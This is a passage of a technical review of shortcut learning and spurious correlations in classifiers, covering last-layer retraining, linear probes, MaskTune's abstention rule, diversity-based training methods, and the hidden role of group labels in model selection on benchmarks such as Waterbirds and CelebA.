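Some of the gain comes from balancing the classes rather than from undoing a shortcut. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each class and no group labels. They reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, against 92.4% with balanced groups. But the Waterbirds validation set already shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. This isn't true of CelebA, where balancing the classes reached 73.7%, against 87.0% with balanced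 groups.

Refitting also has limits. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture when shape and texture suggest different classes. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of such a network on pictures with their natural textures removed, and the share of conflicting images that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from the start on the pictures without natural textures reached 81.4%.

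### Do robust training methods learn better features?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare the representations produced by different training methods. They trained networks with ERM, Group DRO and two methods that give rare groups or classes more weight. Then they froze the networks and refitted only each network's last layer, using the same kind of group-balanced data for all of them. If Group DRO had produced a better representation of the bird, its advantage should have remained after the refitting.

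| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Refitting the last layer largely removed the robust methods' advantage over ERM. Across six image and text datasets, none beat ERM by more than one or two points afterward. The best Group DRO networks mostly gained nothing from refitting, which suggests that Group DRO had mainly found good weights for features that ERM also learns.

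Izmailov and colleagues did not test masking. MaskTune would allow an easy test, which is to refit the last layers of $m_{\text{initial}}$ and $m_{\text{final}}$ on the same balanced images. If $m_{\text{final}}$ still did better, that would mean masking had improved the features. Chen and colleagues made this check for FeAT, and most of its advantage over ERM disappeared.

In one experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, random erasing, which blanks out a random block of each training image, lowered the refitted accuracy on Waterbirds. They suspect that it pushes the network towards the background, because a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background. As support, they report that a linear classifier could identify the background slightly better after random erasing (91.8% against 91.4%), but that difference is within the variation between runs.

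### How much comes from pretraining

The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of robust method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. Networks with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The same held for satellite images, though not for chest X-rays, where refitting seldom helped. A large pretrained ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds with plain ERM training and a refitted last layer.

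The features may not come from ERM on the task at all, which complicates the case for ERM. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, without fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned the whole network. A ConvNeXt pretrained only on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. The ConvNeXt that reached 97.2% started from different weights, which had also been fine-tuned on standard ImageNet. ImageNet contains many birds, and most published work on Waterbirds starts from ImageNet weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns features.

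A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images. On CelebA it came closer to the pretrained networks, possibly because CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds.

### Networks trained from scratch

Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNets from random weights on synthetic images, which removed the help from pretraining. Like those of Shah and colleagues, each image paired an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half with something harder in the bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label, while the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. They trained a network on each version, then fitted a logistic regression to its frozen features on group-balanced images.

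At 95% and 99%, the classifier recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained without the digit, so a few exceptions were enough for ERM to learn it. At 100%, the network had 0% worst-group accuracy before refitting, and it is less clear how much of the harder feature it had learned. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the digits alone, so it could not learn the harder feature, and fitted the same kind of classifier to that network.

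| Bottom half | Network trained on digits alone | Network trained on both halves, digit always right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | About 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control |

Training on both halves helped only in the first row. A network that has learned to recognise digits evidently has filters that also separate coats from dresses, so high accuracy on coats and dresses does not show that it learned about clothes. For cars and trucks the feature was nearly missing, which fits both Shah and colleagues' results and SIFER's poor performance on the same pairs.

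In a further test, Kirichenko and colleagues gave each of five classes of digits its own colour. When colour always predicted the class in training, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. They report no control for this test, so some of the 77.3% may come from filters that would carry shape information anyway.

Untrained networks show how large that effect can be. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of large letters, each built from small copies of another letter. A linear classifier using the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

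Their main experiment gives the clearest support for the view that the other features are missing. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, a linear classifier could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network and shape much less well. In two upper layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than before training, so training had suppressed a feature that predicted every label correctly. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, training suppressed texture in the same way. Training always favoured the feature that was easier to read from the untrained network.

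### The same method on both kinds of network

Alavi ran PEEL in two forms, one that retrains the whole network on edited images and one that retrains only the last layer. The network for the cat and dog images started from random weights, and the one for Waterbirds-2S started from ImageNet weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Cats and dogs, from scratch | Waterbirds-2S, pretrained |
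|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 66.5% |
| PEEL, last layer only | 19.0% | 95.7% |
| PEEL, whole network | 71.3% | 98.2% |
| DFR with group labels | 43.6% | 89.6% |

Alavi concludes that the first network never represented the animals, while the second represented the birds but mostly weighted them incorrectly. The second conclusion is well supported, since training a new last layer recovered 29 of the 32 points that full retraining gained.

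The first claim is stronger than the numbers support. Each test group contains as many cats as dogs, so a last layer that ignored the shortcuts and guessed would score about 50% in every group. A score of 19.0% means that the retrained layer still followed the shortcuts, which could be due to how Alavi trained it as well as to what the features lacked. DFR did better with group labels but also stayed below 50%, and it had very few examples from the rarest groups. A direct test would measure how well a classifier can distinguish cats from dogs using the frozen features when the shortcuts are random.

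Retraining the last layer was clearly not enough on this network. Pretraining may not explain the whole contrast between the two experiments, because they also differ in the number of shortcuts and the difficulty of the core feature. PEEL's full retraining restarts from the initial weights and runs for 40 epochs, so its success does not show that a network could learn a missing feature in one epoch of fine-tuning, as in MaskTune.

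### When the exceptions drive learning

A feature that is missing early in training may appear later. Examples that contradict the shortcut keep large losses, so they escape gradient starvation and can come to dominate the updates. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, call this *shortcut saturation*.

They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The table shows how many of 30 runs learned the true rule. A run counted if, at some point, it got every example right on a test where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. The attention heads in the table are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions.

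| Training examples where the shortcut holds | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut trapped the smaller network but helped the larger one. At 90%, the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times that from the other examples for the smaller network, and about 17 times for the larger one.

A large ratio does not mean that the exceptions are winning. Let $r$ be the share of examples where the shortcut holds, and let $g_s$ and $g_a$ be the sizes of the average gradients on those examples and on the exceptions. If training has stalled because the two pull in opposite directions and cancel, then

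$$r\,g_s = (1-r)\,g_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{g_a}{g_s} = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is 9 when $r = 0.9$. The smaller network had almost exactly this ratio, with the two gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions, so it looks stuck. Only the larger network had the capacity to turn the remaining gradient into a new rule.

The larger network's result at 50% is odd, because the shortcut carries no information there and so cannot be what prevents learning. Imbalance seems to have helped the network find a rule it did not find otherwise, though Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs at the 90% setting found the new rule, but 15 of those lost it again.

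This result agrees with the one on paired images, where a network learned the harder feature when 1% of examples contradicted the digit, although odd-and-even sums are very different from photographs. When no examples contradict the shortcut, there is no gradient from such exceptions to teach the harder feature, and this is where hiding the shortcut can help most.

### Probing for the second feature

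A practitioner can check a particular network with a *linear probe*, the kind of classifier that these studies fitted to frozen features:

1. Collect images in which the second feature varies independently of the shortcut, and label them for the second feature. If most waterbirds in the set are on water, the probe can succeed by reading the background.
2. Run the trained network on the images, record the activations of its last hidden layer, and fit a logistic regression to some of them.
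3. Measure the probe's accuracy in each group on the remaining images.
4. If possible, compare it with a network trained on data without the shortcut, which indicates how much better the features could be.

High accuracy in every group means that a new last layer is enough, but not that training on the task created the feature. Testing that requires a control, such as the network's starting weights. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe can also succeed by extracting its target from a rich mixture of mostly unrelated features.

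Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or merely hard to extract. *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) notes this in a study of networks that estimate depth from projected stripes. The distinction matters little for choosing a method. The network's last layer is also linear, so it cannot use information that a well-fitted linear probe cannot find, and the lower layers have to change in either case.

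The test is hard to run without the knowledge masking is meant to replace. When the second feature is the core feature, ordinary class labels are enough for the probe, but someone must still know the shortcut well enough to find images where it doesn't predict the class. Fitting the probe on those images is already deep feature reweighting, so masking is needed only if the probe's accuracy is too low.

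## Using the models before and after masking to decide when to abstain

MaskTune produces two networks, $m_{\text{initial}}$ and $m_{\text{final}}$. So far only the second has classified test images, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also use the two together to decide when to abstain. If one network relies mostly on the grass and the other more on the cow, disagreement between them suggests that an image is unlike the training data, and the system can abstain.

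*Selective classification* lets a classifier abstain, for example so that a doctor can examine a difficult X-ray. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, describe such a classifier by its prediction $f(x)$ and a selection function $g(x)$, which is 1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities measure its performance:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

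A classifier that answers on 900 of 1,000 images and gets 45 of those wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 5%.

Under the simplest rule, *softmax response*, the network answers only when its highest class probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold should be set on images outside the training set, because networks are more confident on images they have trained on. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set it so that the network would answer on 75% of CIFAR-10 training images, the network answered on only 64% of the test images.

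Softmax response does little to catch errors caused by shortcuts, because a network that recognises cows by the grass may be just as confident that a horse in a field is a cow.

### Multiplying two probabilities

The strict version of MaskTune's rule answers only when both networks predict the same class. That gives no control over coverage, so in practice Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two probabilities for each class $i$ and answer $i$ only if

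$$P_i^{\text{initial}} \cdot P_i^{\text{final}} > \gamma.$$

They choose $\gamma$ on validation images. For 90% coverage, it is the value that would make the pair abstain on a tenth of them.

Suppose that for a cow on a beach, $m_{\text{initial}}$ gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 and $m_{\text{final}}$ gives it 0.30. The products are 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 for "camel" and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for "cow". Both are below $\gamma = 0.5$, so the pair abstains. A product can exceed 0.5 only if both networks give the class a probability above 0.5, so at this threshold the pair answers only when the networks agree. With a lower threshold, which high coverage may require, the pair can answer even when they disagree. With $\gamma = 0.25$, it would answer "camel" here.

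The rule also gives up some of what masking gained. In this example $m_{\text{final}}$ alone would have correctly answered "cow".

### When the two models agree

Proposition 2 describes when the strict rule would abstain in a much simpler setting, linear regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and the proposition assumes that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the *minimum-norm* solution.

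Let $s$ be the masked feature and $z$ the list of remaining features. Their values on the training examples form a column $S$ and a matrix $Z$. The minimum-norm weights for predicting $s$ from $z$ on the training data are

$$\beta = Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} S.$$

The proposition states that a model trained with $s$ and a model trained without it agree on a new input if and only if $s = \beta^\top z$. In other words, they agree exactly when the masked feature relates to the others as it did in training. Subtracting one model's prediction from the other's shows why:

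$$f_{\text{with}}(z, s) - f_{\text{without}}(z) = \hat{w}\,(s - \beta^\top z)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the first model's weight on $s$. The proof assumes that it is not zero, since otherwise the models would agree everywhere.

The smallest example has one training point, with $s = 1$, $z = 1$ and $y = 1$. In the model with both features, the weights must add up to 1, and weights of 0.5 each give the smallest sum of squares. In the model without $s$, the weight on $z$ must be 1. If $s$ stands for grass and $z$ for a cow, the second row below is grass with no cow.

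| New input | Model with $s$ | Model without $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$, $z = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $s = 1$, $z = 0$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $s = 0$, $z = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $s = 2$, $z = 2$ | 2 | 2 |

The two models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the true rule is $y = z + u$, where $u$ is another feature that was 0 in training. Both models give $u$ no weight, so at $s = z = u = 1$ they both predict 1, but the answer is 2. The masked feature still matches the others in this case, and the proposition does not cover changes in anything else.

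The proposition's assumptions don't hold for MaskTune on deep networks. The proposition's second model is never given $s$, whereas $m_{\text{final}}$ starts from the weights of $m_{\text{initial}}$ and classifies unmasked images. If $m_{\text{final}}$ still relies on the grass, both networks can make the same mistake with high confidence. MaskTune's masks also hide a different region of each image, often incompletely, instead of deleting the same feature from every image. SGD on a deep network may not find a minimum-norm solution, so there is no comparable formula for the disagreement.

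### Results on three image datasets

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested the product rule on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Cats vs. Dogs. They compared it with softmax response and three methods that build abstention into training. SelectiveNet adds an output that learns whether to answer. Deep Gamblers adds a "don't know" output alongside the classes. One-sided Prediction (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020, *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*) looks for the largest region of inputs it can assign to each class with few false positives, and abstains outside those regions.

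The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Target coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | One-sided Prediction | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.58 | 11.07 | 10.81 | 9.74 | 8.96 |
| | 95% | 8.74 | 8.34 | 8.21 | 6.98 | 6.54 |
| | 90% | 6.52 | 6.45 | 6.14 | 4.67 | 4.74 |
| SVHN | 100% | 3.86 | 4.27 | 4.03 | 4.27 | 3.68 |
| | 95% | 1.86 | 2.53 | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
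| | 90% | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 100% | 5.72 | 7.36 | 6.16 | 5.93 | 4.83 |
| | 95% | 3.46 | 5.10 | 4.28 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| | 90% | 2.28 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.74 | 1.94 |

The MaskTune paper says its method beats all the others on all three datasets at 95% and 100% coverage. But in its results, One-sided Prediction is marginally ahead on SVHN at 95%, with 1.83 against MaskTune's 1.84 (lower is better). At 90%, One-sided Prediction leads on CIFAR-10 and Cats vs. Dogs. Most of the gaps between the two methods at 90% and 95% are no larger than MaskTune's variation between runs, so it is fairer to call them tied at those levels.

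MaskTune's lead over softmax response is clearest at full coverage, where it never abstains and only combines the predictions of two networks. Going from 100% to 90% coverage reduced the error by 60% for both methods on Cats vs. Dogs, and by 74% for MaskTune and 73% for softmax response on SVHN. MaskTune gained much more from abstaining only on CIFAR-10, where its error fell by 47%, against 32% for softmax response. Much of its advantage therefore comes from more accurate predictions, and combining networks often improves accuracy whatever the second one has learned. A useful control would pair $m_{\text{initial}}$ with a network fine-tuned on randomly masked images.

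The starting networks may differ too. The softmax response errors at full coverage are identical to those Gangrade and colleagues report for their standard classifiers, so the baselines appear to come from their paper. MaskTune's networks have the same ResNet-32 architecture but come from separate training runs, and the results do not include the error of $m_{\text{initial}}$ alone. The error measure is also unclear, because the MaskTune paper does not specify whether it counts mistakes as a share of all images, as Gangrade and colleagues do when they limit error, or as a share of answered images, as selective risk does. The second figure is about a ninth higher at 90% coverage, enough to reverse the closest comparisons.

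The choice of network can matter more than the choice of abstention rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a VGG-16 network with plain softmax response and measured a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89% at 90% coverage, well below every CIFAR-10 figure in the table.

### Abstaining when there is a shortcut

None of these three datasets has a planted shortcut, and the test images come from the same sources as the training images, so the experiments don't test the situation that motivates the rule. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested that situation in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using softmax response on ERM networks for five datasets with known shortcuts. As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA.

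This happens because a network that relies on a shortcut can be most confident on the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose it labels 40 of 100 blond men correctly. If a stricter confidence threshold makes it answer for only 50 of them, and 10 of those answers are right, accuracy drops from 40% to 20%. Even where abstaining helped every group, it could widen the gaps between them. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

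When Jones and colleagues started from Group DRO networks, which had similar accuracy in every group, abstaining improved accuracy in all the groups. MaskTune's rule might catch some of the confident mistakes without group labels, because a network that relies on the hair could give a different prediction from one that relies on the face. It would probably abstain on many of the blond men as a result. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities.

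### Training models to disagree from the start

MaskTune gets its second model by fine-tuning one that is already trained. Other methods train several models, together or one after another, and penalise them for being similar.

The method that needs the least data is from Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. It trains many small classifiers on the same features $h$, usually taken from a shared network. For each pair of classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$, it adds a penalty at every training example:

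$$\nabla_h\, g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h\, g_2(h)$$

The gradients show which features each classifier's top score is sensitive to, and their product is large when both scores are sensitive to the same features. This resembles the gradient penalty in "find another explanation", but needs no rounds. It also needs no data beyond the training set.

*DivDis*, from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compares predictions instead. It trains one network with two or more output heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, while a second loss makes each pair of heads statistically independent on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used:

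$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_1)\, p(\hat{y}_2)\big)$$

This loss is the mutual information between the two heads' predictions. If the unlabelled images show cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the ground agree half the time, and the loss is zero. A head that always gave the opposite answer to the first would be using the same feature. Mutual information penalises that too, because either answer can be predicted from the other.

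*D-BAT*, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks in sequence. The first learns by ERM. The second fits the same labels, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. With two classes, the penalty is

$$-\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right)$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the first network's probability for class 0, and so on. If both networks give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1, the penalty is 0.20.

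Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second network learns the other feature in a setting where two binary features both match the label perfectly in training. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the features conflict. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can use that difference as a new shortcut, relying on the grass in images like the training ones and reversing its answers on the unlabelled ones.

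Results on the paired digits and photographs depended heavily on the unlabelled data. When the digit always predicted the label in training, ERM scored at chance on tests where only the photograph did. D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabelled images that combined digits with cars and trucks at random, but only 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. DivDis exceeded 75% with random combinations of the original digits and vehicles. D-BAT and DivDis can therefore work when the shortcut never fails in the labelled data, where Bonsai and FeAT have no mistakes to learn from, but they need unlabelled examples in which it does fail.

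Lee, Yao and Finn also removed every bird on the wrong background from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for DivDis and 33.4% for their implementation of the gradient penalty. Both methods used two classifiers, which is a hard test for the gradient penalty because Teney and colleagues ran it with 8 to 96.

### Choosing one of the models

When several models fit the training data equally well, accuracy on similar data is not enough to choose between them, so the methods also use other information.

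| Method | What makes the models differ | Extra unlabelled data | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskTune | Masked training images | None | Always $m_{\text{final}}$, or both with abstention |
| Teney and colleagues | Penalty on aligned gradients | None | Left open; results use the best model on test data |
| DivDis | Independent predictions | Images from the intended setting | 16 labelled images by default, or heat maps |
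| D-BAT | Penalty on agreement | Images from outside the training distribution | Validation accuracy, or an average |

DivDis chooses between its heads using labels for the images on which they disagree most. For example, the label for an image of a cow on sand shows which head classifies the animal and which classifies the background. On the paired images, one label was enough to pick the better head. A person can also compare the heads' Grad-CAM maps and choose the head whose map highlights the right object, which requires no new labels.

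Teney and colleagues separate training from selection, so their figures are the accuracies that a perfect choice of classifier could achieve. They joined images from MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 into one, and made all four parts predict the label. None of 32 networks trained from different seeds did noticeably better than chance without the MNIST digit. When they trained 96 classifiers with the gradient penalty, the best one for each part reached 95.8%, 84.7%, 71.7% and 61.7%. The gain was much smaller on BAR, the activity photographs, where the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers rose from 64.9% to 67.1%.

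They had picked the best model by its score on test images, so that score could have been just luck. To check, they took the classifier that did best on PACS art and tested it on photographs from VLCS. Its AUC for detecting horses and people was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best classifier trained without the penalty.

D-BAT can also keep both networks and average their probabilities, which gives an uncertain answer wherever they disagree. This comes closest to MaskTune's use of two models. To test it on unfamiliar images, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and showed them pictures from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave a class more than 90% probability, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensembles. However, D-BAT's training had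 included unlabelled pictures from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, so it had some exposure to objects outside the classes it was learning. MaskTune needs no such pictures, but its abstention rule has not yet been tested in this way.

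## What "without group labels" leaves unsaid

DivDis and D-BAT train without group labels, but choosing between the resulting networks still requires outside information. Methods that produce a single network have the same problem, though it is less visible. "Without group labels" usually means only that the training loss ignores them. Researchers may still use group labels to decide which settings to use, when to stop training, which version of a method to publish, or which benchmarks to test it on.

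*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) groups methods by whether they have group labels for the training data, for the validation data only, or for neither. The table classifies several methods this way, including two that are new to this report, Learning from Failure (LfF) and CVaR DRO. LfF trains two networks side by side. It pushes the first towards the shortcut, and trains the second with more weight on the examples where the first has a high loss. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of training examples with the highest loss.

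| Group labels for | Methods |
|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Group DRO |
| Validation data only | JTT, LfF, CVaR DRO, SIFER on CelebA |
| Neither | MaskTune, NeuronTune |

Deep feature reweighting is hard to place, because it refits its last layer on labelled validation images.

The scheme leaves out what researchers learn from group labels while developing a method. Suppose they try ten masking rules on Waterbirds and CelebA and publish the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. Anyone can run the published method without group labels, but the researchers used those labels to choose its masking rule.

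### Choosing settings without group labels

Results on CelebA show how much model selection can matter. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list worst-group accuracy for three methods that train without group labels, both with and without group labels on the validation images.

| Method | With validation group labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |

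Without the labels, all three do worse than the 47.2% listed for ERM. JTT loses half of its worst-group accuracy, although it trains the same way in both columns, giving extra weight to an early network's mistakes. The average accuracies look less reliable, because each method has the same average in both settings (88.0% for JTT), which is unlikely if selection picked different networks.

The usual substitute for worst-group accuracy is average accuracy on validation images, which the smallest group hardly affects. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set. If the validation set has the same mix, raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 80% adds only 0.34 points to the average. If the network also loses 0.4 points on everyone else, its average falls, and choosing by average accuracy would favor the original network.

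Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, found that early stopping can make this worse. When they trained a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds, validation accuracy rose for several epochs on birds with mismatched backgrounds, while accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds fell before recovering. Most birds have matching backgrounds, so average accuracy fell too. A rule that stops training when average validation accuracy drops could therefore stop just as the network was starting to recognise birds on mismatched backgrounds.

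They call the cost of choosing settings without group labels the *price of unawareness*:

$$\text{price of unawareness} = \frac{\max_{\gamma}\, \mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{acc}})}$$

Here $\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)$ is worst-group accuracy on test images with settings $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\text{acc}}$ are the settings with the highest average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that the lack of group labels does not reduce worst-group accuracy.

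The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so networks that handle the rare combinations well already score higher on average accuracy. Researchers can therefore select by average accuracy and still benefit from someone's knowledge of the groups. To avoid this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted the validation images to match the training mix. They also ran their own search for settings, because earlier researchers may have used group labels to choose the published ones.

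The table gives their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with a ResNet-18. The last column is approximate and is the first column multiplied by the price of unawareness.

| Method | Setting with the best average accuracy | Mean over all settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 46% |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 60% |
| LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 68% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 54% |

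The only MaskTune setting they varied was the threshold. Selecting it by average accuracy did worse than picking it at random, which would have given 46.8% on average. The selected network had a higher average accuracy than ERM (98.2% against 97.7%) but a lower worst-group accuracy, which suggests that it relied on the background even more. The last column is somewhat optimistic because it uses the test images to find the best setting.

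On CelebA, selecting by average accuracy lowered MaskTune's result only slightly. The selected network reached 37.0%, compared with a mean of 29.9% over all thresholds and about 40% at the best one. All of these are far below the 78.0% that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and 15% of the training images, so their experiment was not an exact repetition. They were also proposing a rival method.

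That method, TAB, avoids the selection problem because it adds no settings to those of ordinary training. It trains a network, records every training example's loss at each epoch, and splits each class into two clusters by loss history. It then repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network from scratch. TAB reached 55.9% on Waterbirds, the best result there without group labels. On CelebA it reached 40.0%, compared with 85.7% for Group DRO. TAB relies on the smaller cluster containing many of the exceptions, but on CelebA that cluster contained only 41% of them, and repeating examples raised the exceptions' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9.4%.

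### What the masking methods tune on

MaskTune normally sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the heat map's mean for every dataset, so it needs no tuning on each one. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose this value because it "works better in general", but they do not say which score they compared. If it was worst-group accuracy, they used group labels to help set the threshold, though one value for every dataset still carries much less information about the groups than a separate search on each would. The same question applies to MaskTune's learning rate and single epoch, because they needed some measure of what the network forgot to find that longer training makes it forget old features.

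SIFER has more settings to tune, including the position and depth of its auxiliary classifier and how often it erases features. On BAR, the activity photographs, its accuracy was about six points higher when Tiwari and Shenoy tuned it on a fifth of the test images than on a fifth of the training images. Neither way of tuning needs group labels, but the test images supply similar information because they all contradict the shortcut.

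The coloured digits show how much can depend on this choice. Colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly in training. Tiwari and Shenoy tuned SIFER once with validation images whose colour was random, and once with images whose shape was random.

| Random in the validation images | Test accuracy, colour scrambled | Test accuracy, shape scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Shape | 52.4% | 99.6% |

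Both networks were trained on the same images, but the first relied on shape and the second on colour. Whoever chose the validation images decided which feature counted as the shortcut.

NeuronTune finds the neurons to suppress by comparing their activations on right and wrong predictions in validation data. This requires only class labels, but it works much better on examples the network was not trained on. The table shows the worst-group accuracy Zheng and colleagues got using training data and using validation data.

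| Dataset | Neurons chosen on training data | Neurons chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 58.5% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 42.0% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 80.0% | 82.4% |

They suggest that the network may have memorised patterns in its training data. A network that fits its training data makes few mistakes on it, which leaves NeuronTune little to compare. On Waterbirds, the validation set also provides many more useful mistakes than a random sample of the training data would, because half of its birds are on the wrong background.

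To select a network without group labels, Zheng and colleagues sum the magnitudes of the activation differences over all neurons and classes, $\sum_{i,y} |\delta_i^y|$, and choose the network with the highest total. They report that a high total is a good sign of robustness in practice. Checking this claim against worst-group accuracy requires group labels, even if people who later use the score don't need them.

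### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Class labels are always available in these tasks, so one alternative is to select by *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Asaad and colleagues tuned their method, GERNE, this way when they had no group labels. GERNE computes gradients on two batches, one with a weaker shortcut than the other, and extrapolates from the more biased gradient past the less biased one. Without group labels, it builds the batches by separating the examples that a first network classifies confidently from the rest. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for both ways of selecting.

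| Dataset | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 86.3% | 74.2% |
| CivilComments | 71.0% | 63.1% |

Worst-class accuracy was a good substitute only on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, using it erased GERNE's advantage over ERM, which scored 63.2%. Other methods had similar losses on CelebA in the same comparison, with Group DRO falling from 78.5% to 68.3% and deep feature reweighting from 86.3% to 73.7%.

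Asaad and colleagues attribute the difference between Waterbirds and CelebA to the validation sets. In Waterbirds, half of each class contradicts the shortcut, so a network that relies on the background has low accuracy on at least one class. In CelebA, most blond people are women, and the few blond men have little influence on the score for the blond class. In the training set they make up 5.7% of it. With the same share in validation, two invented networks would compare as follows:

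| Network | Blond women | Blond men | Whole blond class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies more on gender | 95% | 40% | 91.9% |
| Relies more on hair | 90% | 80% | 89.4% |

If the blond class is the worse one for both networks, selecting by worst-class accuracy picks the network that gets most blond men wrong. Worst-class accuracy is still a better criterion than average accuracy in this case, because blond men make up 5.7% of the score instead of 0.85%. But it corrects mainly for small classes, and a small group inside a large class still has almost no effect on the score.

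### Two explanations for the same data

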